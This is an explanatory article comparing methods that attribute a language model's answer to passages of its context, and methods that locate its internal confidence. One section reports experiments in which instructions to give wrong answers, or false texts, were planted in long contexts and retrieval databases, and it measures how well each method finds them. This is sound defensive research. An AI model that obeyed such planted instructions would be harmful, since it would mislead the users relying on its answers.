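# Input attribution and internal confidence in language models: which context token mattered, and where the model represents that it knows the answer

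## The two questions and how they differ

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, continues a text one small piece at a time. Input attribution and the localization of internal confidence are two ways to examine its answers. Input attribution means finding which parts of the input produced the output. Context attribution does this for a prompt, scoring its words or passages by how much each contributed to a given answer. Internal confidence is a signal in the network's intermediate values that predicts whether the answer is correct, or how much confidence the model will state or show in its behavior. Localizing it means finding where in the network that signal is.

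Both lines of work address the same practical problem: fluent text looks much the same whether the model took it from a document, recalled it from training or made it up. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) opens with an airline chatbot that confirms a 90-day window for claiming a bereavement fare when no such rule exists. The example is based on a real case in which Air Canada was held liable. The airline might have wanted to know whether the reply was based on any policy page, and also whether anything inside the model marked the reply as doubtful. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other.

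Studying internal signals requires access to a model's internal values, so most of the studies use models whose weights are public, usually with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their findings are mostly untested on the largest commercial systems.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture as a series of additions. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers,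 so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states.

A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. An attention head at one position assigns weights to the positions up to and including its own, combines transformed information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the current hidden state. The feed-forward block runs next, and researchers have likened it to a lookup in a memory of learned patterns. Because attention in these models uses only the current and earlier positions, the hidden state at the last word of a question cannot depend on an answer the model has not yet written.

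After the final layer, the model converts the last position's hidden state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little except relative to the others. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

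The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For an answer of several tokens, it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to about −0.05 and a probability of 0.02 to about −3.91. Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is. It is the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's probability times its log-probability, with the sign flipped. A prediction split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.06 if the model puts 0.99 on one token and 0.01 on the other.

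### Two kinds of hallucination

A model can draw an answer from contextual knowledge, meaning information in its prompt, or from parametric knowledge, meaning information that training stored in its weights. The errors that people call hallucinations divide along similar lines. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate factuality from faithfulness. A factuality error is false about the world, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error contradicts the given context or lacks support in it. Their example is a summary that puts the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the passage to be summarized names the Great Lakes region. (Their faithfulness category also takes in ignored instructions and self-contradictory reasoning, which matter less here.)

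Other papers use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meaning of "extrinsic" has changed. An extrinsic hallucination used to mean a statement that nobody could verify from the source text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines it as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and keeps "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the input. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) applies "extrinsic" to failures of stored knowledge, and objects that the faithfulness/factuality split conflates where an error came from with the standard for judging it.

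The objection has some force, because a model can copy a mistake from a passage and give an answer that is faithful but false, with the context as its source rather than the model's memory. The distinction is still useful if it only specifies whether an answer is judged by its consistency with the prompt or by its truth about the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also made the distinction this way, before chatbots were common. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews how the terms have changed and separates hallucination from factuality, because judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. Anyone comparing detection results across papers has to check which errors each paper counted.

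### The attribution question

Take one prompt x made up of units, which may be tokens, sentences or whole documents, and choose a number F(x) that the model computes from it. Attribution assigns each unit i a score for its contribution to F. The most direct score comes from deletion:

score of i = F(x) − F(x without i)

The quantity F is the attribution target. If F is the log-probability of the answer the model gave, the score is the removal effect, which is how much that log-probability falls when the unit is removed from the prompt. To compute it, one measures the log-probability of the original answer under the shorter prompt, without generating a new answer.

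*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition for language models. A context attribution method takes a list of sources, here pieces of the context, and returns one real number per source for one generated response. *ContextCite* mostly uses sentences as sources, and it deletes only from the context, never from the user's question. A context attribution near zero for a remembered answer therefore means only that the answer depends little on the passage. The answer still depends on the prompt, because the question has to say what is wanted. In an example from Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, a small model completes a sentence about the capital of France, and the word "France" receives a high score although there is no passage.

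*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing removal-based methods differ in only three choices: how they remove a feature, which model behavior they explain, and how they summarize the results into a score for each feature. Other methods use gradients or attention weights and need no deletion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against reading attribution scores as causal effects, since most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference input. The effect of removing a token has a better claim to be causal, because someone changed the prompt and observed the result. But it shows only how this model responds to this shortened prompt, which may be a kind of text that was rare in the model's training data.

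### The localization question

Localization uses many questions instead of one prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) have the model answer each question, then compare the answer with a reference and label it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict this label from the hidden state at a chosen layer l and token position t, using the hidden states from every run. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of how well each predicts correctness. Because answers differ in length, the position must be defined by a role that exists in every run, such as the last token of the question or the token containing the answer itself ("Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut).

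The number on such a map is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe that gave every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50 would reach an AUROC of 1, though its scores would be useless as probabilities.

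A high AUROC shows that a hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as correlational. A second form of localization therefore measures how much the model's confidence changes when a researcher alters a hidden state. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the hidden state at (l, t) with the one from a different run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and records the change in some output, such as the model's stated confidence. This resembles deletion in attribution, except that the researcher changes an internal vector instead of a piece of the prompt.

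### Where they part

The most visible difference is that attribution scores pieces of text that a user can read and delete, while localization scores places inside the network. A localization result such as "layer 18, last token of the answer" does not show which sentence mattered.

The word "attribution" can cover methods for both questions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training examples and to the model's own components, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) treats scoring tokens and scoring attention heads as the same question about different objects. Activation patching for confidence closely resembles attribution to components. Probing belongs in a different category, which Ferrando and colleagues call decoding information and separate from methods that look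 for what is responsible for a prediction. Confusingly, they call those methods "behavior localization" and include input attribution among them.

The two questions also differ in what they explain. Context attribution normally explains why the model gave a particular answer, and it works equally well on true and false answers because it uses no information about which answers are correct. A correctness probe needs reference answers from outside the model. The difference in what the two questions explain is partly a matter of habit, since a researcher could set F to the entropy of the prediction and measure which words in the prompt made the model less certain. This would explain a form of confidence, but the result would still be scores for words and would not show where in the network the uncertainty arises.

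The two questions also differ in how much data they need. Attribution needs only one prompt. Computing an AUROC takes at least one correct and one wrong answer, and training a usable probe takes many more. A trained probe can score individual answers, but the claim that a given layer carries the signal is about a population of answers and has exceptions. An AUROC of 0.85 means that, ignoring ties, the probe scores the wrong answer higher in 15% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. This contrast is not absolute either, because Covert and colleagues include methods that measure a feature's influence over an entire dataset, and patching can be done on a single pair of runs.

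### One question, four cases

Clara Wendt is a fictional minor Austrian botanist born in Graz. A user asks a model where she was born and supplies a passage about her. The model's training text may or may not have included her birthplace, and the passage may or may not mention it. The probabilities below are invented, and the effect is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the whole passage is removed.

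| Could the model recall the birthplace unaided? | Does the passage state it? | Answer | Probability with passage | Probability without | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Graz | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| No | Yes | Graz | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| Yes | No | Graz | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| No | No | Vienna | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Removal effect distinguishes the row in which the model had to read the passage, but it cannot separate the other three. It is 0.07 both when the model knew the answer and the passage repeated it, and when the model knew nothing and guessed Vienna. The value is low for both the remembered fact and the guess because the answer would have been about as likely without the passage.

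Confidence, approximated here by the answer's probability, separates the guess from the other cases but doesn't show whether the answer was based on the supplied document. The probability is 0.95 when the model took the birthplace from the document and 0.91 when it recalled the birthplace from training.

Combining the two measurements seems to help. A high effect with high confidence suggests that the model read the answer in the passage, a low effect with high confidence suggests that it remembered the answer, and a low effect with low confidence suggests that it guessed. In the top row, however, the passage states the birthplace and the model also knows it. The measurements resemble those for pure recall, so they don't show whether the model used the passage. A confident guess can also look like recall. If training had taught the model that Austrian scientists tend to come from Vienna,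 it might give Vienna a probability of 0.88 with the passage and 0.87 without it. A probe on hidden states might distinguish such a guess from a remembered fact when the output probability does not, but whether probes do so is an empirical question.

These cases are not unusual. Brink and colleagues tested whether three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could supply names from Wikipedia passages without seeing the passages, and the models supplied roughly half of them.

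### What caused the answer and what supports it

A different passage about Wendt might mention that she studied in Vienna but not where she was born. A model with no other information about her could answer "Vienna" with a probability of 0.60, against 0.14 without the passage. The removal effect is then 1.46, clearly higher than for the plain guess. The sentence about her studies caused the answer, but it doesn't support the claim that she was born in Vienna.

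*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, whether by containing the same words, by paraphrase or by logical entailment. It doesn't depend on the model: if another model produced the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it. Contributive attribution finds sources that mattered to a particular model's output, as judged by a counterfactual. In the formal definition, which concerns training data, the counterfactual is a model trained without the source. An appendix extends the idea to material in the prompt, where the counterfactual is the prompt without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopt that version, so context attribution as described above is contributive.

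Contribution and corroboration can each occur without the other. The Vienna sentence contributes to the answer but does not corroborate it. In the top row of the table, the passage corroborates "Graz" but contributes almost nothing, since the model would have said "Graz" anyway. A citation that a chatbot prints beside its answer is typically a corroborative claim, and even a good citation may have played no part in producing the answer. A contributive score can also expose a misreading that no search for supporting evidence would find, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues give as a main reason for wanting such scores.

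Contributive attribution can be graded or all-or-nothing. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the all-or-nothing version with a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changed the reply to "3,475,000 meters", the source would not count as contributing, because both replies make the same claim. It would count if the reply became "at least 3,000 kilometers". A score based on loss, which rises as the answer's probability falls, can change in either case. Removal effects are graded in this way, so a small positive value like the 0.07 for Graz is compatible with an answer whose text would not have changed.

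### Knowing, being confident and being correct

Saying that a model knows a fact means that it has passed a test. Brink and colleagues count a name as known if the model gives it in response to any of three differently worded prompts without the passage. They chose this generous rule to keep facts the model might have remembered out of the group it could only have gotten from the passage. A stricter rule might require the same answer to every wording. Neither rule measures the model's confidence, and neither guarantees that the answer is true if the tester checks only for consistency.

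Stored information goes out of date. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which, asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, names Tokyo. The answer fits the training data, so the model could reasonably be confident in it, but the Paris games had already taken place. On their definitions this is a factual error, not a hallucination. In their reverse case, a document in the prompt places the 2024 games on Mars, and the model answers Paris when the user asks what the document says. That answer is true about the world but unfaithful to the document, so a probe trained on real-world correctness and one trained on faithfulness would need opposite labels for it.

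A model may also know an answer but not output it. Orgad and colleagues find cases where a probe on the hidden states picks the correct answer to a question while the model consistently generates a wrong one. If the probe's choice reflects something the model has stored, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

"Confidence" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a signal that predicts whether the answer is right or one that predicts how sure the model will sound. The two would coincide if the model's stated confidence tracked its accuracy perfectly, but a model can be sure of a wrong answer, such as Tokyo. A probe for stated confidence that gave Tokyo a high score would then be working properly.

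## Scoring context by removing it

Methods that score pieces of context by the effect of removing them differ mainly in which pieces they remove together, and this choice matters most when two pieces carry the same information.

### One passage at a time

Leave-one-out computes the removal effect of each of a context's n passages separately, putting each one back before deleting the next. Each deletion takes one forward pass (a run through all the layers), which gives the probability of every token in the original answer. The full context also needs a pass, so the total is n + 1 (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). If each passage is a single sentence, a long article can require hundreds of passes. In the sample that Cohen-Wang and colleagues took from TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article had 166 sentences and the longest had 872.

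The method needs the probability of a fixed answer but no access to hidden states. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that models available only through a company's interface typically don't provide this probability. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences saying that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

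Redundancy is a bigger problem. Suppose two sentences in a context each state the answer to a question, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with both sentences, 0.93 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither. Deleting one sentence lowers the log-probability by only ln 0.95 − ln 0.93, or about 0.02, because the model can still read the answer in the other. Each sentence therefore scores 0.02, although deleting both lowers the log-probability by 2.94. Each score is correct for the deletion it describes, but someone reading the scores would conclude that the model had hardly used the context.

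This case is common because retrieval systems often return overlapping passages. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a concrete example of the same leave-one-out failure.

### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with redundancy by measuring a passage's effect in the company of every possible subset of the others. Let v(S) be the log-probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in S. The Shapley value of passage s is

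φ(s) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with s) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out s. The factorials have a simple interpretation. If one starts with an empty context and adds the passages one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the chance that exactly the passages in S come before s. The Shapley value is thus the average gain from adding s, over all orders.

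Two redundant sentences can be added in only two orders. The sentence added first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.93, a gain of 2.92 in log probability, and the second raises it from 0.93 to 0.95, a gain of 0.02. Each sentence comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1.47, the average of the two gains. Shapley values always add up to the effect of deleting all the sentences, which here is 2.94.

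Leave-one-out is still useful, because Shapley averaging can give two sentences that are both needed the same scores as two duplicates. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) use the example of a context which says that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. A model needs both sentences to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. If the probability of that answer were 0.95 with both sentences and 0.05 otherwise, each would have a Shapley value of 1.47, the same as each duplicate. Leave-one-out would give each needed sentence 2.94 and each duplicate 0.02. It is therefore suited to checking whether the answer would survive the loss of one source, but not to finding every source that could have produced it.

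Exact Shapley values for n passages require the answer's probability under every subset of them, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes, or more than a million for 20 passages. In practice, researchers sample e random orders of the passages and average over those, which takes roughly e × n forward passes.

### Fitting a model to random deletions

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, avoids going through the sentences one by one. It keeps or deletes each sentence with probability one half, records the probability p of the original answer under the resulting context, and repeats this a fixed number of times, often 32. It then converts each probability to a logit, g = ln(p / (1 − p)), since probabilities stop at 0 and 1 and a straight line does not. Finally it fits a linear model

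g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

in which vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was absent. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, known as LASSO, minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

With the penalty, 32 deletion patterns are enough for a context of, say, 98 sentences, whereas ordinary regression would need at least as many patterns as sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a handful of sentences change an answer's probability by a factor of two or more. When so few sentences matter, the number of patterns needed grows with k log n, where k is the number of sentences that matter and n is the number in the context. Scoring the context then takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The 32 passes can run in parallel and be reused for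 every statement in a long response.

The linear model assumes that effects add up, but the effects of redundant sentences don't. When fitted without the penalty to all four combinations of the two duplicates above, it gives each a weight of 2.94 on the logit scale. These weights show that both sentences matter, but the model's predictions are poor. It puts the answer's probability at 0.78 with one sentence, where the true value is 0.93, and at 0.16 with neither, where the true value is 0.05.

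The problem gets worse as more sentences repeat the answer. If five sentences each state it, any one of them matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one random deletion pattern out of 16. All five are missing in one pattern out of 32, so a run with 32 patterns would contain, on average, one case in which the answer becomes unlikely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify this as a probable failure case and suggest holding out a few deletion patterns to check whether the fitted model predicts them.

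### Cutting the cost of leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues keep leave-one-out as the goal and look for cheaper ways to approximate it. AttriBoT, their system, combines several shortcuts:

- It stores the intermediate attention results for the text before each deletion, which the deletion can't affect. This removes about half of the arithmetic and made the computation about 1.6 times faster in practice.
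- It deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps the paragraphs with the largest effects, and only then deletes single sentences within them.
- It has a smaller model from the same family read the large model's answer and compute the scores. The small model can also merely discard unpromising passages, leaving the large one to score the rest.

The last of these works better than one might expect. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88. In combination the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, to the point where scoring an answer could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. (An even cheaper route is to predict removal effects from attention weights, as Cohen-Wang,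 Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do for less than the cost of one forward pass.)

Starting with paragraphs is safe only if the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. But for two duplicate sentences in the same paragraph, the sum is 0.04, while the effect of deleting the paragraph is 2.94. AttriBoT would rightly keep that paragraph and then give each duplicate a score of 0.02, as exact leave-one-out does. Liu and colleagues count an approximation as good if it recovers the passages with unusually high leave-one-out scores, so missing both duplicates counts as correct in their tests.

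### Searching a long context

TracLLM, a method from Wang and colleagues, searches for the K passages that contributed most to an answer, in contexts that may be many thousands of words long. It splits the context into halves, then quarters, and so on until there are more than K groups. It scores each group as a unit, for instance by its Shapley value among the groups, then keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in two. It repeats the scoring and splitting until every remaining group is a single passage.

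With 200 passages and K = 5, the method scores 8 groups and then at most 10 groups in each of five further rounds. With one random order per round, this takes at most 58 passes, while applying Shapley values directly requires 200 for each order. In general, the number of passes grows with K × e × log n instead of e × n. Computing time falls proportionally less than the number of passes because the early groups are long.

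TracLLM also averages only a passage's largest gains, for example the top fifth. When several passages could each produce the answer alone, a passage adds almost nothing in any order where another of them came first, and these near-zero gains would dilute its average. The method can also run several scoring methods and keep each passage's highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that the search with ordinary Shapley values finds the responsible passages if either any one of them is enough to produce the answer or all of them are necessary, provided K is at least their number. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, they instead measure how much the new answer's wording overlaps with the old one's.

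### How researchers grade the scores

Nobody has an independent record of what a model used, so the standard tests of attribution scores also rely on deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two. The top-k log-probability drop measures how far the answer's log-probability falls after deleting the k highest-scoring passages together. A larger drop is better. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of scores. A researcher deletes new random sets of passages, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the passages that remain, and computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means that the predictions rank all the deletion patterns in the correct order.

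The grades can disagree when the context contains the two duplicates and a minor sentence whose deletion always lowers the log-probability by 0.05, whatever else is present. Leave-one-out ranks the minor sentence first, because deleting one duplicate lowers the log-probability by only 0.02. This gives leave-one-out the better grade at k = 1. At k = 2 it deletes the minor sentence and one duplicate, for a drop of 0.07, while the Shapley ranking deletes both duplicates, for a drop of 2.94. Although leave-one-out ranks the wrong sentence first, its LDS over all eight combinations of the three sentences is only slightly lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.93 for Shapley values.

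### How the methods compare

Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who introduced ContextCite, tested it on up to 1,000 examples from each of TyDi QA, HotpotQA and a news summarization dataset. They generated responses with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and scored each sentence separately, deleting the top one, three or five sources. With only 32 deletion patterns, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and textual similarity on both grades. Deleting the sources it found also caused larger drops than deleting those found by Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values through a weighted version of the same regression.

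In tests where instructions planted in the context hijacked the model's response, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. However, two of the test sets had only about 20 cases each.

Wang and colleagues made this test harder by planting several copies. They took 100 long documents from each of three datasets, inserted at five random places in each document an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and divided the text into 100-word passages. In a separate experiment, they added five false texts per question to a database and gave the model 50 texts retrieved from it. The table shows precision, the share of flagged passages that were malicious, and seconds per answer for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset from each experiment.

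| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue): precision | Seconds | False texts (Natural Questions): precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 patterns | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out performs poorly, as expected from the redundancy example, with precision between 0.17 and 0.34 on all six datasets. Sampled Shapley values do much better, but the planted-instruction test estimated them from only five random orders. If any one of five copies of an instruction is enough to produce the output, a given copy has about a one-in-three chance of never coming first among the copies in five orders, and would then get almost no credit. This may explain part of the gap between sampled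 Shapley values and TracLLM.

The method in the fourth row, which gives the model one passage at a time and checks how likely it makes the answer, was nearly as accurate as TracLLM with about a hundredth of the computation. It worked because each planted text was enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. It would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, since neither sentence alone supports the conclusion. The experiment is good evidence against using leave-one-out to find repeated attacks, but weaker evidence that replacing it requires an elaborate search.

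A more recent comparison by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, applies both standard grades to four methods. One of them, *TokenShapley* (2025), scores individual tokens by looking up similar stretches of text instead of deleting anything. These are the results on TyDi QA for two models of 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: top-1 drop | LDS | Qwen3-8B: top-1 drop | LDS |
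|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 50.2 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 49.8 | 0.56 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. AttriBoT has the largest top-1 drop in six of them, and ContextCite has the largest in the three with Llama. Exact leave-one-out has the largest possible top-1 drop by definition, so AttriBoT's shortfall on Llama must come from its approximations or from a detail of the setup.

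Trinh and colleagues argue that such rankings partly reflect how closely each method matches the metric. Leave-one-out computes the top-1 drop itself, and the LDS tests predictions about the kind of random deletions used to fit ContextCite's weights. TokenShapley, which uses hidden states rather than the answer's probability, does badly on both metrics. The metrics are reasonable if "contributed" means "would lower the answer's probability if deleted". But they can't show that this is the best definition, and they disadvantage any method that uses a different one.

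As an alternative, Trinh and colleagues test whether the model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly with only the top passages, and whether it fails without them. This test still deletes text, but it counts correct answers instead of measuring probabilities. TracLLM ranks third on most of the likelihood grades but first in seven of nine settings on this test. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and only the top passage, TracLLM scores 0.46 and ContextCite scores 0.20. The choice of method should therefore depend on whether the user cares about the wording the model produced or its ability to answer.

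### What a score licenses

A high removal score means that a text made one model's answer more likely, but not that the text is true. In the attack experiments, the malicious passages had the highest scores, so the methods are useful for finding them.

Judging whether an answer is correct takes a step beyond attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attribution scores to select the top sources for Llama-3-8B's own answer, then gave the model only those sources and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the model's replies separated correct from incorrect answers substantially better than when it saw the whole context.

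A low score is harder to interpret. The passage may be irrelevant, the context may contain a duplicate of it, or the model may be able to produce the same information from memory. The passage may also affect a statement through an earlier part of the response. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement may be attributed to no source, because the computation holds the first one fixed and the model can work out the age from it. Passage-level scores are therefore weak evidence of where an answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 for using them to tell answers drawn from the context from answers drawn from memory, against 0.79 for comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the context.

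A score also doesn't show how sure the model is, because it measures how much the answer's probability changes, not how high it is. Deleting a passage might lower an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, or from 0.19 to 0.01. The removal effect is 2.94 in both cases, but in the second the model had less than a one-in-five chance of giving the answer even with the passage present.

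## Scoring context from gradients and attention

Deletion methods need a forward pass for every deletion pattern. Gradients and attention weights take less compute because a single run of the model gives a score for every token. Gradients also make it easy to change the attribution target, for instance from the logit of one word to the sharpness of the whole prediction.

### Gradient times input

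The gradient of a quantity F lists how fast F changes as each of its inputs changes. A word can't change by a small amount, but the numbers in its embedding can. A backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers, gives the gradient for every token's embedding at once. If token t has an embedding with coordinates xₜⱼ, its score is

gradient times input for t = Σⱼ xₜⱼ · ∂F/∂xₜⱼ

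For the linear function F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the point (1, 1), the scores are 3 and 2, the amounts by which F falls when x₁ or x₂ becomes zero. Language models aren't linear, so the score extrapolates from the slope at one point to the effect of a large change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) objects to gradient methods because a gradient measures sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what removing a word would do. Nothing in ordinary training keeps a model close to linear over a change that large.

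Redundancy shows how badly the extrapolation can fail. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a token that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and suppose that either token is enough to produce the answer:

f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

The function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if its token is present and 0 if it is absent, has slope 1 − x₂ in x₁ and 1 − x₁ in x₂. Both slopes are zero when both tokens are present, so gradient times input scores each token zero, even though removing both would lower f from 1 to 0. Leave-one-out fails on duplicate sentences for the same reason, since the remaining copy still supplies the information when the other is removed.

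### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced a remedy. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where both slopes are 1 − α. The average of 1 − α as α goes from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so each token scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline. This property, known as completeness, holds for any differentiable F.

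Shapley values would also be 0.5 each, and neither they nor integrated gradients can distinguish duplicate tokens from indispensable ones. If the answer needs both tokens, so that f = x₁x₂, each token's slope along the path is α, which also averages 0.5. Gradient times input separates the two cases because it gives each indispensable token a score of 1.

In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over several points, often 20, each of which takes a forward and backward pass. With α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, the two redundant tokens get 0.475 each instead of 0.5. Researchers also choose how to combine the scores of an embedding's coordinates into one score. Adding them preserves completeness and the sign. Some researchers take the length of the vector instead, which makes every score positive, so a token that lowered F looks the same as one that raised it.

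Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients by listing properties that a good attribution method should have, such as giving the same scores to two networks that compute the same function. Several later sets of axioms also single out the method. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the straight path in advance, so none shows that the straight path is right for text.

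### Choosing a baseline

Completeness makes every score relative to the baseline, and it is unclear which baseline should represent a missing word. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives for RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in masked words: the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding, and the average of all embeddings. It notes that attributions are reliable only if the baseline is suitable. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, uses the embedding of a single space.

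For a model like RoBERTa, the mask token is a natural candidate for the baseline because training taught the model to treat it as a gap. Most of this research studies autoregressive models, which predict the next token and have no equivalent. Madsen and colleagues argue that such a model never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information, so its response to one is extrapolation. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked words, and they use its mask token as the baseline. This gives the path a meaningful starting point, but the points in between are still blends of two embeddings and don't correspond to any token the model saw in training.

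One variant, sequential integrated gradients, masks only the word it is scoring, so the path stays closer to real text. But by completeness, the word's score must equal the effect of masking that word alone. This is the same as leave-one-out, so the two redundant tokens would score zero.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu of *AttriBoT*) traced the gradients that integrated gradients sums along the path from a zero baseline in Llama-3.2 1B. Close to the baseline, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens. The paper attributes this to the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the earliest positions whatever words are there. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The large gradients near the baseline dominated the sum, so the final scores obscured the word that seemed to matter. *GrAInS*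 (2025), which uses token attributions to steer models, instead found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, for both text-only models and models that also take images. How well the method works probably depends on the model and the baseline.

### Why raw attention weights mislead

Attention weights are an imperfect measure of attribution, although the model already computes them and they record how heavily each position drew on each earlier one. Even a position with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if the transformed vector the weight multiplies is close to zero, or if later layers don't use the result. After the first layer, the hidden state at a word's position also contains information from earlier words, so attention to that position isn't simply attention to that word.

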